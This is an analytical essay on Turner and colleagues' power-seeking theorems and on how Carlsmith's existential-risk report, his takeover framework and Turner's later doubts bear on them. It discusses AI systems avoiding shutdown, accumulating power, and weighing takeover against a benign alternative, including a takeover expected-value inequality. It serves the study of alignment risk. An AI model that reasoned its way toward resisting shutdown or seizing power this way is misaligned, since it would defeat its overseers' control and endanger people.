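# Carlsmith and Turner on the power-seeking theorems as evidence about advanced AI

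## What the optimal-policy theorems prove

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If true, it would help people predict the behavior of very capable AI systems without knowing their goals. For years the case for it rested mainly on informal argument. Then Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for simplified environments. They showed that in many of these environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, pointed to the result as a formal version of his own argument. Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, later came to doubt that it has much to do with real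 AI systems. Using the theorems as evidence requires knowing what they prove, including the conditions that summaries can easily omit.

### Why researchers wanted a proof

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", among them self-protection and the acquisition of resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built to play chess, which has a reason to resist being switched off because it can't play chess once it is off.

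Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea in terms of reasons. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if the agent places no value on its own survival. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

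Some readers found this reasoning obvious and others found it preposterous. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, noted that earlier arguments had been "purely philosophical" and offered a mathematical model. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions, and it can use resources from one region to bring about what it values in another. Extra resources can only widen its choices, so it will take them from a region it is indifferent to unless its goals give it a reason not to. The model comes close to assuming that resources are useful, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that anyone who already accepted Omohundro's view would find the theorems trivial.

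Turner and his co-authors wanted to derive the tendency from the structure of the environment instead. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell had suggested that fears of power-hungry machines come from projecting human instincts onto them, and a proof about goals in general would avoid that dispute. Turner also wanted to explain a result from earlier experiments, in which penalising agents for changing their ability to pursue randomly generated goals also protected things he cared about but had never specified. He told the podcast AXRP that he had no formal explanation for this, and that he wrote the second paper to find out what about the structure of the world causes it.

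### States, rewards and POWER

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP models an environment as a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. A policy assigns an action to each state. The agent's total reward is the sum of its rewards at each step, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy does better on it. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as their formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents".

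For power they borrow a view from philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V*(s, γ) for the best total reward the agent can get starting from state s. Averaging that quantity over many reward functions R, drawn from a distribution D, gives a measure of how well placed the agent is at s, whatever its goal turns out to be. With two corrections this becomes their definition:

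$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The fraction in front rescales the total, which would otherwise tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER.

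### Twenty-four goals in a small world

In a simple example, an agent in a start state has two actions. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a junction from which the agent can go to any of three end states, A, B or C. Shutdown and the three end states each repeat for ever. If only the average reward per step counts, the rewards at the start and the junction make no difference, because the agent visits each at most once and spends the rest of time elsewhere.

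The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Shutdown is the best choice only when it has the value 4, which happens in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by going to the junction. The junction also has more POWER than shutdown if the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Its POWER is 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws, while shutdown's is 1/2, the mean of a single draw.

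The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by rearranging its values among states. Strictly, Turner and colleagues rearrange the values over every state, including the start and the junction. With six distinct values on six states, the orbit has 720 members, and the split is 180 to 540, the same proportions as before.

Their phrase "most reward functions" means that, for every reward function, at least as many variants in its orbit strictly favour one action as strictly favour the other. Ties count for neither action. For example, a goal that puts a reward of 1 on a single state and 0 everywhere else has six variants in this world. Three favour the junction, one favours shutdown, and two (with the reward on the start or the junction) are indifferent. The definition implies that at least half of each orbit makes the favoured action at least as good as its rival.

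In one respect, this result is stronger than a majority over all reward functions taken together, because it rules out any family of goals, closed under swapping, in which shutdown is usually optimal. It is weaker in another respect because it weights every variant equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others.

If shutdown is best in some arrangement of values, the proof swaps its value with A's, so that A has the top value and the junction is best. Different starting arrangements yield different results, so the junction is best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown. The same swap works with B and with C, which gives the three-to-one ratio. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner generalised this result: if one set of options contains n separate copies of another,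 the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n+1) of every orbit. This bound is 3/4 for three end states against one, and more than 99.9 per cent for a thousand against one.

### The theorems and their symmetry condition

The idea of a copy carries over from the small world to larger ones. One set of possible futures contains a copy of another if some exchange of states turns every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger. In such an exchange, each state either trades places with one other state or stays where it is.

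Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate. If the futures open after action *a* contain a copy of the futures open after action *b*, then *a* tends to lead to more POWER and also tends to be optimal, subject to side conditions about which states the agent can reach by other routes. A "future" here is a discounted record of how often the agent visits each state, so the copy has to match in timing as well as in shape. Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. Even the small world above lacks the required symmetry, because shutdown starts repeating one step earlier than A, B or C can.

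Theorem 6.13 relaxes the requirement by considering only long-run behaviour. It compares the patterns into which agents that maximise average reward can settle. A pattern is the share of time spent in each state. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any state with the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best for some goal, then for most reward functions the optimal pattern lies in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller. Proposition 6.12 shows that access to more patterns tends to bring more POWER as γ reaches 1. The results about optimality hold for any distribution over reward functions, including one that puts all its weight on a single known goal. The results about POWER require bounded rewards so that the average exists.

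A corollary applies to shutdown. When at least two states in which an agent could stay for ever are within reach, agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any given one of them. A robot that tends not to idle for ever in the middle of a room may still pass through it. But a shutdown state has no exit, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. Running into a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run patterns within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, and the great majority of those look nothing like the game's own score.

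### Why the result is not a tautology

POWER measures how useful a state is for achieving goals, but it isn't true by definition that optimal policies tend to head for states with more of it. Appendix B of the paper has a counterexample. One action leads north, to a state from which the agent can reach three long-run outcomes. The other leads north-east, to a state from which it can reach two of those three. With independent, uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern state 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

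This is because the best of the three outcomes is in the shared pair for two-thirds of goals, and for those goals the northern route is a detour. POWER averages how well the agent could do, while the frequency of optimality counts for how many goals a move is optimal, however small its advantage. The two measures can rank moves differently, and the symmetry conditions are needed to make them agree.

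### What falls outside the proofs

The theorems assume that the agent's policy is exactly optimal and that its environment is finite and fully observable, so the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and Tadepalli open their 2022 sequel by noting that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may be far from optimal. The theorems also allow reward functions to assign any number to each state. In practice, designers often reward features of a state, such as speed or distance from a target, and Turner warned that a swapped version of such a function may be impossible to express in terms of those features.

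In the model, POWER is the agent's own ability to reach its goals, and the theorems also do not imply that gaining it takes power away from anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why this happens. They also state that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

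A commenter posting as Ofer challenged the theorems' conditions more forcefully in long online exchanges with Turner. He argued that the theorems generally do not apply to environments with randomness, that they may fail in environments with cycles, and that they do not apply in states where the agent can take a reversible action. He also complained that readers had to absorb roughly twenty definitions to tell which environments qualified.

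His point about randomness is the strongest. He imagined a Pac-Man in which one ghost moves at random. The final screen records where the ghosts are, so a player who runs into a ghost now is certain to end on one particular screen, while a player who survives the next step can no longer be certain of reaching any particular screen. Swapping states cannot turn a certain outcome into a spread of possible ones, so the options after surviving contain no copy of the option of dying now, and the proof about Pac-Man does not carry over to this version. Some random environments do qualify, such as one where every option is a coin flip between two end states of its own, but the probabilities have to match exactly. The current version of the paper acknowledges that "irregular stochasticity" can make the condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy.

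Turner replied that environments which almost have the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. He quickly sketched why and did not regard the gap as a huge deal. His sketch is plausible for a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, but less so for the random ghost. Suppose we replace A, B and C in the small world with three lotteries, each spread evenly over a hundred end states of its own, with all rewards again uniform between 0 and 1. Every lottery is then worth close to 0.5, and the best of the three about 0.52. Shutdown, which still has a single fixed reward, becomes the best choice about 48 per cent of the time, up from 25. Going to the junction is still best slightly more than half the time, but the example shows that heavy randomness can weaken the tendency as well as the proof.

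The objection about cycles is a valid warning, because a loop of three states has no copy among loops of two. But an environment with cycles can still meet the theorems' conditions, as Turner and colleagues' running example does with loops on both sides.

Ofer's claim about reversible actions is too broad for the current version of the paper. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down or step to a neighbouring state, where it can stay or come back. The step is reversible, but Proposition 6.9 still applies. His claim is stronger when both actions being compared are reversible. The paper proves that two states that can reach each other in one step have almost the same POWER for a patient agent (γ close to 1).

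He also described a one-way street, where a car can wait at each position or move on to the next, and the last position amounts to shutdown. Waiting preserves the most options. But if there are five positions and the best reward is equally likely to be at any of them, it is optimal for four goals in five to leave the first position at once, which gives up an option. Turner replied, also correctly, that the theorem concerns where the agent ends up, and that for four goals in five it is optimal to stop before the last position. A similar dispute over whether a robot would break a vase in its path ended when Turner narrowed his claim from "most agents will not break it" to "most will not break it immediately".

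Turner agreed that the paper had needed a clearer account of when the results apply, and he gave a working rule in the exchange. The rule concerns forks where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set will tend both to be optimal and to seek POWER. Waiting and moving on do not form such a fork on the one-way street, because a car that waits can still move on later. Shutdown usually does create one, because it rules out everything the agent could do while running. The current version of the paper describes the same kind of fork and adds that such forks "seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions", a judgement about the world that the theorems do not establish.

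## How Carlsmith uses the theorems and what he warns about

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems beyond human control will cause an existential catastrophe (an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future) by 2070. He cites Turner's paper twice, both times in a footnote. Only the argument around those footnotes shows how much his case depends on it.

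### Six premises and an estimate

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070: | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI system | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
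| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers, since his low-end and high-end inputs gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to above 10 per cent. He had given that figure two months earlier in a Harvard talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, where he said he had become more worried, especially about premises two to five. He repeated it in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), which announced a condensed version for the Oxford University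 Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*.

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that instrumental convergence matters most to the third and fourth premises. If power helps with almost any objective, then an AI with a flawed objective has a reason to seek power, and objectives that give no such reason may be hard to find.

Carlsmith calls the relevant systems APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that model is good enough to represent what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans its moves, but its model covers only the board, so it is not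 strategically aware.

Carlsmith assumes less about agents than the theorems do, which assume fixed reward functions and exactly optimal policies. He says he wants to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization". The systems he considers may have objectives that are complicated, short-term, or change from one situation to another.

### His version of instrumental convergence

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. By this definition, an employee who cleverly steals from the company is misaligned, but one who just gives a bad presentation is not. Not all misaligned behaviour involves seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. This could do serious harm, but the AI isn't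 trying to acquire more computing power or to stop anyone from replacing it.

Carlsmith argues that if an APS system misbehaves on some inputs by planning strategically towards a problematic objective, then in general and by default we should expect it to also seek power in unintended ways on some inputs.

In the report, the thesis requires only that some physically possible inputs would lead to power-seeking, and the system may never receive them. At Harvard, Carlsmith made a stronger claim, that misaligned behaviour on some inputs strongly suggests misaligned power-seeking "on those inputs too". The grid AI fits the report's thesis if some far-fetched emergency would lead it to hack into other computers. The Harvard version implies that it would probably seek power during the same storms in which it cuts off town B.

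The third premise needs a different kind of support because it concerns the inputs that systems will actually receive. Carlsmith discusses those inputs separately, when he considers how developers might control a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances.

### Where Turner's paper comes in

Carlsmith first cites Turner when he describes power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. He refers readers to Turner and his co-authors for "a more formal definition". In arguing for instrumental convergence, he writes that power is extremely useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", so an agent that understands its situation will generally have an incentive to seek it. He cites the same paper again in a footnote, as "a formal version of a similar argument".

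He then suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. If the agent prefers some outcomes to others, then, other things equal, having more options makes it more likely that the agent can reach a better outcome. He adds that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking".

This is the intuition behind the theorems, and "similar" is a fair description of the relationship. But his informal argument leaves more to establish than "almost by definition" suggests. If power is whatever helps with many objectives, it is almost automatically useful, but agents won't necessarily pursue it. Thorstad separates these two claims using the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Turner and his co-authors proved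 a link between how useful options are and which ones an agent chooses, but only for optimal policies in environments with the right symmetries. Carlsmith's conclusion also concerns power over humans, which POWER does not measure.

Carlsmith also cites as support Bostrom's list of useful intermediate goals, which includes survival, better technology and protection of one's current objectives from change. He adds an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much planning this involved, and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

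When an audience member at Harvard asked why anyone should believe the hypothesis, Carlsmith gave three reasons. First, he suggested going through particular forms of power, such as energy or intelligence, and asking which objectives each would serve. Second, he pointed to humans and asked whether our liking for money is a quirk of our species or a structural feature of being an agent with aims. Third, he cited Turner's "formal results", saying that for a large class of objectives, a system optimising for one of them has a strong reason to reach states with many more options. He explained that if the objective ranks final states, more options give access to more of those states.

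That explains the intuition well, but he didn't mention the symmetry condition or the assumption of optimality. Ofer posted his objections to the theorems in the comments under the transcript.

Carlsmith's report relies little on the theorems, and every step of his argument would remain without the two footnotes that mention them. When he explains his 40 per cent estimate for the third premise, he discusses the difficulty of controlling objectives, the chance of deception and the incentives facing developers, but doesn't mention Turner. Thorstad likewise treats Carlsmith's informal reasoning and Turner's theorems as separate defences of instrumental convergence, and finds neither sufficient.

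### Carlsmith's doubts about the thesis

Carlsmith stresses that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim about a wide variety of APS systems, and that exceptions are possible in principle. The grid AI might plan carefully to send electricity only to town A without ever considering power-seeking plans. Training could produce such a system, because developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they observe, and this may also discourage the thinking behind it.

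Carlsmith replies that the gap in the system's planning would have to be oddly specific. The system can use its model of the world to work out how power would help, and it uses that model to pursue a bad objective, yet it would have to skip over power-seeking plans every time. Selecting for this, he writes, feels like "a delicate dance". Ben Garfinkel, who commented on the report, compared this to the way most people rarely consider murder as a means to their ends, perhaps because others have taught them not to. Carlsmith answers that murder seldom serves people's objectives anyway, partly because they object to it in itself. If it consistently did, he would expect people to consider it much more often.

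This reply doesn't settle the matter, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does. In explaining his probability for the third premise, he says it seems plausible that selecting very strongly against observable power-seeking "goes a long way". The word "observable" is important because, as he notes elsewhere in the report, a developer who penalises an AI for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that the developer would detect.

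A system might also have flawed objectives that power would not help it achieve. For example, the grid AI might favour town A but give a very low score to any plan that involves unintended power-seeking. Carlsmith replies that building such a system is probably about as hard as giving a system good objectives in general. He expects difficulty partly because training selects for good performance, which can come from the wrong objective. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, an AI may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits.

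He then considers two objections based on human beings. Humans plan strategically, but many show little interest in power beyond what they need for a secure life. Carlsmith attributes this partly to circumstances. Few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He concedes that behaviour depends on how an agent's objectives, abilities and circumstances combine, and he thinks this may help people control AI systems whose objectives are imperfect.

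The other objection is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and AI systems will not share that history. Carlsmith says that some versions of this objection do not address his argument, which depends on power being useful, not on AI systems resembling humans. But he takes one version seriously, which is that evolution did not select for creatures that leave power alone, so developers who aim for AI systems that do may find it fairly easy to build them.

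His most general doubt concerns the concepts themselves. He calls this part of the argument one of his "top candidates for ways that the abstractions employed might mislead". It depends on a prediction with three conditions:

- (a) In some circumstance, a system would be planning in pursuit of problematic objectives.
- (b) Seeking power in that circumstance would promote those objectives.
- (c) The system's model of the world puts it in a position to recognise this.

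If all three hold, we should by default expect the system to seek power in that circumstance. Carlsmith says he tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that such predictions would be valid. This supports the inference but makes the definitions harder to satisfy. He warns against shifts in meaning, such as using a loose idea of planning when judging whether companies will build APS systems and a strict one when predicting what those systems will do. He credits Rohin Shah with emphasising objections like this. Shah co-wrote Turner's paper, so the objections can't be put down to hostility towards formal work on the subject.

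In a footnote, Carlsmith tries to make the case for power-seeking without appealing to plans or objectives. Suppose a system reliably brings about outcomes of type X across a wide range of complex circumstances. If we expect this behaviour to carry over to a new circumstance, and seeking power there would promote X, we should expect the system to seek power there. The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the behaviour will carry over, which Carlsmith finds plausible for a system optimised across enough circumstances. But he notes that if training rewarded the system for bringing about X *without* observable power-seeking, there is less reason to expect power-seeking in the new circumstance. This is another form of the question of what training can remove, and he does not claim to have answered it.

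### What the doubts mean for the theorems

Carlsmith raises these doubts about instrumental convergence in general. He doesn't direct any of them at Turner's theorems, and neither of the footnotes that cite Turner includes a warning. Several of the doubts still have implications for the theorems.

The optimal-policy theorems exclude an AI that would benefit from power but never thinks of seeking it, because an optimal policy always follows the best plan available. They also don't model training. They weight every rearrangement of a reward function equally, including the minority that favour shutdown, whereas a developer who penalises power-seeking is trying to make that minority more likely.

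In his discussion of alignment, Carlsmith raises another doubt that applies to the idea of optimality. Some researchers ask whether an AI's objectives would still be safe if it had unlimited abilities. Carlsmith is sceptical that this question generally has a definite answer. He doubts that there is a single "omnipotent Joe", let alone an "omnipotent version of my mom's dog". An optimal policy is well defined in Turner's models because the reward function assigns a number to every state. Applying the theorems to a real system means assuming that its objective is similarly definite, even in situations far from any it has encountered.

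Theorem 6.13 concerns agents that care only about long-run average reward. Carlsmith expects AI systems with short-term objectives to have weaker incentives to seek power, since they have less time to gain and use it. He still sees a danger, because people will want AI to run companies and carry out other long projects.

### When taking over is not easy

Carlsmith's July 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* examines these incentives more closely, concentrating on the extreme case of an AI that tries to take over the world. Such an AI must be able to plan, act on its plans and stick to them, and it must consider plans for takeover. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to take over and then use the power. Even then, trying to take over is rational only if the AI prefers its best takeover plan to what Carlsmith calls the "best benign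 alternative".

He lists five factors that affect this choice: how satisfied the AI would be with the benign alternative, how much it values the world it would control, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failure. He gives no formula, but he assumes that the AI weighs its options in roughly the manner of expected value. In the simplest version, an attempt is rational when

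$$pS+(1-p)F>B$$

Here *p* is the AI's estimate of its chance of success and *B* is the value it places on the benign alternative. *S* is the value of a successful takeover, after subtracting for anything the AI objects to doing along the way, and *F* is the value of a failed attempt.

In Carlsmith's version of an example from Bostrom, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure it exists. If a successful takeover would make the AI certain and a failed one would lead people to destroy the paperclip, then *S* is 1, *F* is 0 and *B* is 0.999. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 99.9 per cent. As Carlsmith observes, even a 1 per cent risk of failure makes the plan look unattractive.

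Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on the assumption that some AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. Given that assumption, an AI can ignore the consequences of failure and probably find a route that avoids anything it objects to doing, so even a slight preference for more control may be enough to motivate a takeover. He finds that prospect "extremely scary". Without the assumption, whether an AI would try to take over depends on the details of its motivations and its alternatives.

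The theorems have trouble representing such a choice. In the small world described earlier, the agent can always reach the junction safely. If trying to reach it carried even a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, no option beyond the junction would be as certain as a benign alternative that leads to a single end state. The symmetry condition would then fail, as it does in the Pac-Man example with a random ghost. The theorems also count the goals that favour an option without measuring the size of the advantage, which a small risk can wipe out.

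In the essay, Carlsmith writes that arguments about what "most motivational systems" would do "quickly diminish in relevance" once developers can exert enough selection pressure on the system they get. This applies almost directly to the theorems, although he doesn't name them. He borrows an analogy from Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to fail. He considers it an open empirical question whether developers can exert enough pressure on an AI's motivations.

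Carlsmith also described his own 2021 report as "somewhat guilty" of paying too little attention to the trade-offs an AI would face. When a reader commented that the report had ignored them, he pointed to passages on controlling an AI's options and incentives, and the reader withdrew the complaint. But Carlsmith agreed that the discussion of instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of the report. It had argued only that a misaligned system would seek power on some inputs, and predicting what a system will do on the inputs it actually receives takes a much broader assessment. He wrote that he knew of no "very clean argument" for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AI systems that could not take over easily. He offered a list of challenges instead, which worried him more the easier takeover became.

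## Why Turner came to doubt that his theorems apply

Turner and his co-authors never presented optimal policies as a literal description of trained AI, and they wrote that they expected later work to extend the theory to "learned, real-world policies". In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner pointed readers to a chapter that attempts this. Yet by 2024 he was calling both sets of theorems irrelevant, partly because of an objection he had heard earlier and rejected.

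### The exchange with Richard Ngo

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the objection in an online discussion of Turner's claim that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. He replied that this depends on how the agent develops. If a system can already make long-term plans but has no goals yet, training it on a random reward function will probably produce such goals. But if training starts from a random neural network, the network will probably get stuck at some mediocre strategy and never form the concept of a goal.

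Turner answered that he had been discussing optimal policies, and Ngo said that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The optimal policy for humans, he argued, would be the best arrangement of neurons for reproduction, and people who had it would probably be born knowing enormous amounts of information. We can't learn anything from this about how actual people behave. Ngo also said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the video game StarCraft but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, an AI that plays it.

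Turner defended studying optimal policies as a simplified first step because they are easier to reason about than nearly optimal ones and some learning algorithms provably converge on them. He conceded that nobody uses those algorithms for serious tasks. He also argued that a theory of optimal policies can rule out some behaviors. For example, he could predict that Garry Kasparov would not let him checkmate in two moves, even without knowing how Kasparov would open the game. Similarly, he argued, if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent can see it too.

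This is a good answer to the complaint that real agents fall short of the optimum, but it assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal its reward function describes. Ngo questioned this at the end of the exchange, saying that the goals agents might learn are very different from the space of reward functions. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan towards outcomes, in which case they could do well on almost any reward function without seeking power. Turner agreed that this was important and that his reasoning assumed "no reward-result gap", but he remained highly sceptical that the idealised theory would make people reason worse.

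Turner later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him was "a serious error" that had made his own work much less impactful.

Turner's view changed gradually. In September 2021 he told AXRP that maximising an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. He based this partly on the theorems, which he still trusted to describe such maximisers even as he doubted whether anyone should build them.

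### Reward as a training signal

In early 2022, Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope re-examined the standard arguments about AI risk and decided that the arguments had glaring problems. That year Turner published the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which he argues against the assumption that he had not challenged in his reply to Ngo.

The argument depends on what reward does during training. In a simple reinforcement learning method, a network with adjustable weights *w* is in state *s*, takes action *a* and receives reward *r*. The training algorithm then changes the weights by

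$$\Delta w=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_{w}\log\pi_{w}(a\mid s)$$

Here π is the probability that the network takes action *a* in state *s*, and the gradient (the term with ∇) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The constant α sets the general size of the steps, and *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The update makes the action more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The reward therefore works like a learning rate for each piece of experience, and the network may never observe it.

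Turner's example is a robot that gets a reward for picking up trash. Training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising trash, looking for it and putting it away. The robot could end up caring about tidy rooms or just having a set of useful habits. The update rule does not require the robot to care about reward, or even have a concept of it.

Turner predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat reward as a kind of utility function, because a utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, while reward changes the network. He later wrote that the best evidence against his prediction comes from humans, whose brains use reinforcement learning and who often care about something closely related to reward.

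The optimal-policy theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. Without that assumption, the 18-to-6 split in the small world described earlier is a count of training signals, not goals, and the theorems don't determine what goal, if any, each signal would produce. An agent might behave optimally throughout training and then pursue something else in a new situation.

Turner later added disclaimers about this to the 2021 paper. In a footnote to the sequel, Turner and Tadepalli concede that they speak "somewhat loosely" when they treat a reward function as a fair description of what an agent wants after training. They add that reward doesn't ensure that an agent will "robustly" optimise reward outside the situations it met in training.

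The argument is less clear for systems that plan by searching through possible futures. In the comments on a later post by Turner, one critic pointed to AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess using a neural network and a search through possible moves. The critic argued that with enough search, the system finds the moves that maximise reward, and the network only saves time. Turner replied that the search relies on the network's learned estimates of how good positions are, and that AlphaZero plays extremely well even without the search. The critic is right about unlimited search in a game with known rules, but with limited search the system maximises a learned estimate that may differ from the reward. Either way, AlphaZero plans towards outcomes that it ranks, which matters for the part of the theory that Turner kept.

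### Retargetability as a repair

A more general theory, already under way, avoids some of these problems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the tendency to keep options open depends on whether changing a decision-maker's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, not on whether the decision-maker is optimal.

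Write θ for the settings, which might be a utility function, a reward function used in training, or something else. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let *f*(A | θ) be the probability that the decision-maker brings about an outcome in A. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ such that, for every θ,

$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\; f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)>f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

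Whenever the settings favour A, the same rearrangement makes them favour B. If *n* different rearrangements do this and never produce the same result twice, then at least *n* times as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A, by the same swapping argument as in the small world.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man who can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks the best outcome chooses death in two of the six arrangements and a fruit in the other four. So does an agent that picks the worst outcome. An agent that picks an outcome at random also survives two-thirds of the time.

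The theorems also cover satisficers, which accept any outcome that is good enough. If the agent picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5, it always chooses a fruit in the two arrangements where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one fruit both qualify, so it chooses death half the time. Death is therefore never more likely than survival. The theorems also apply to agents that usually prefer better outcomes, agents that consider a few random plans and take the best, and, under certain assumptions, agents produced by reinforcement learning. They do not apply to a decision-maker that always chooses death, because it is not retargetable.

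An agent that chooses at random tends to seek power when it picks an outcome at random and then brings it about, rather than making random moves. As Turner pointed out, a Pac-Man that makes random moves soon dies. The theorems leave out the agent's rationality but still assume that it can bring about the outcomes it selects.

For trained agents, the theory treats the whole training process as the decision-maker, which takes in a reward function and produces a trained policy. Retargetability is therefore a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. The reward need not become the agent's goal, as long as changing the reward changes what the trained agent does. For this reason, Turner wrote when he announced the paper that, unlike its predecessor, it "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes".

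The main case study is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about avoiding deadly traps and collecting treasure, in which rewards are so rare that it was long one of the hardest Atari games for AI. Turner and Tadepalli first compare "down" with the other four actions as opening moves. If an agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to choose "down". This example is only introductory, since moving left instead of down is not an attempt to gain power. They then argue that more powerful training processes will be more retargetable, which would strengthen the resulting tendencies, and they speculate that such training could eventually produce agents that take power from humanity.

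In an earlier post Turner had explained the idea with Minecraft, a game with an enormous map, though he noted that the theorems did not strictly cover it. Suppose developers reward an agent for ending up in a particular place within a million blocks of the start. Weak training produces agents that wander near the start wherever the reward is, while stronger training produces agents that can reach distant places. Because most places are distant, most choices of reward would lead an agent with stronger training to acquire a fast way to travel, such as a horse.

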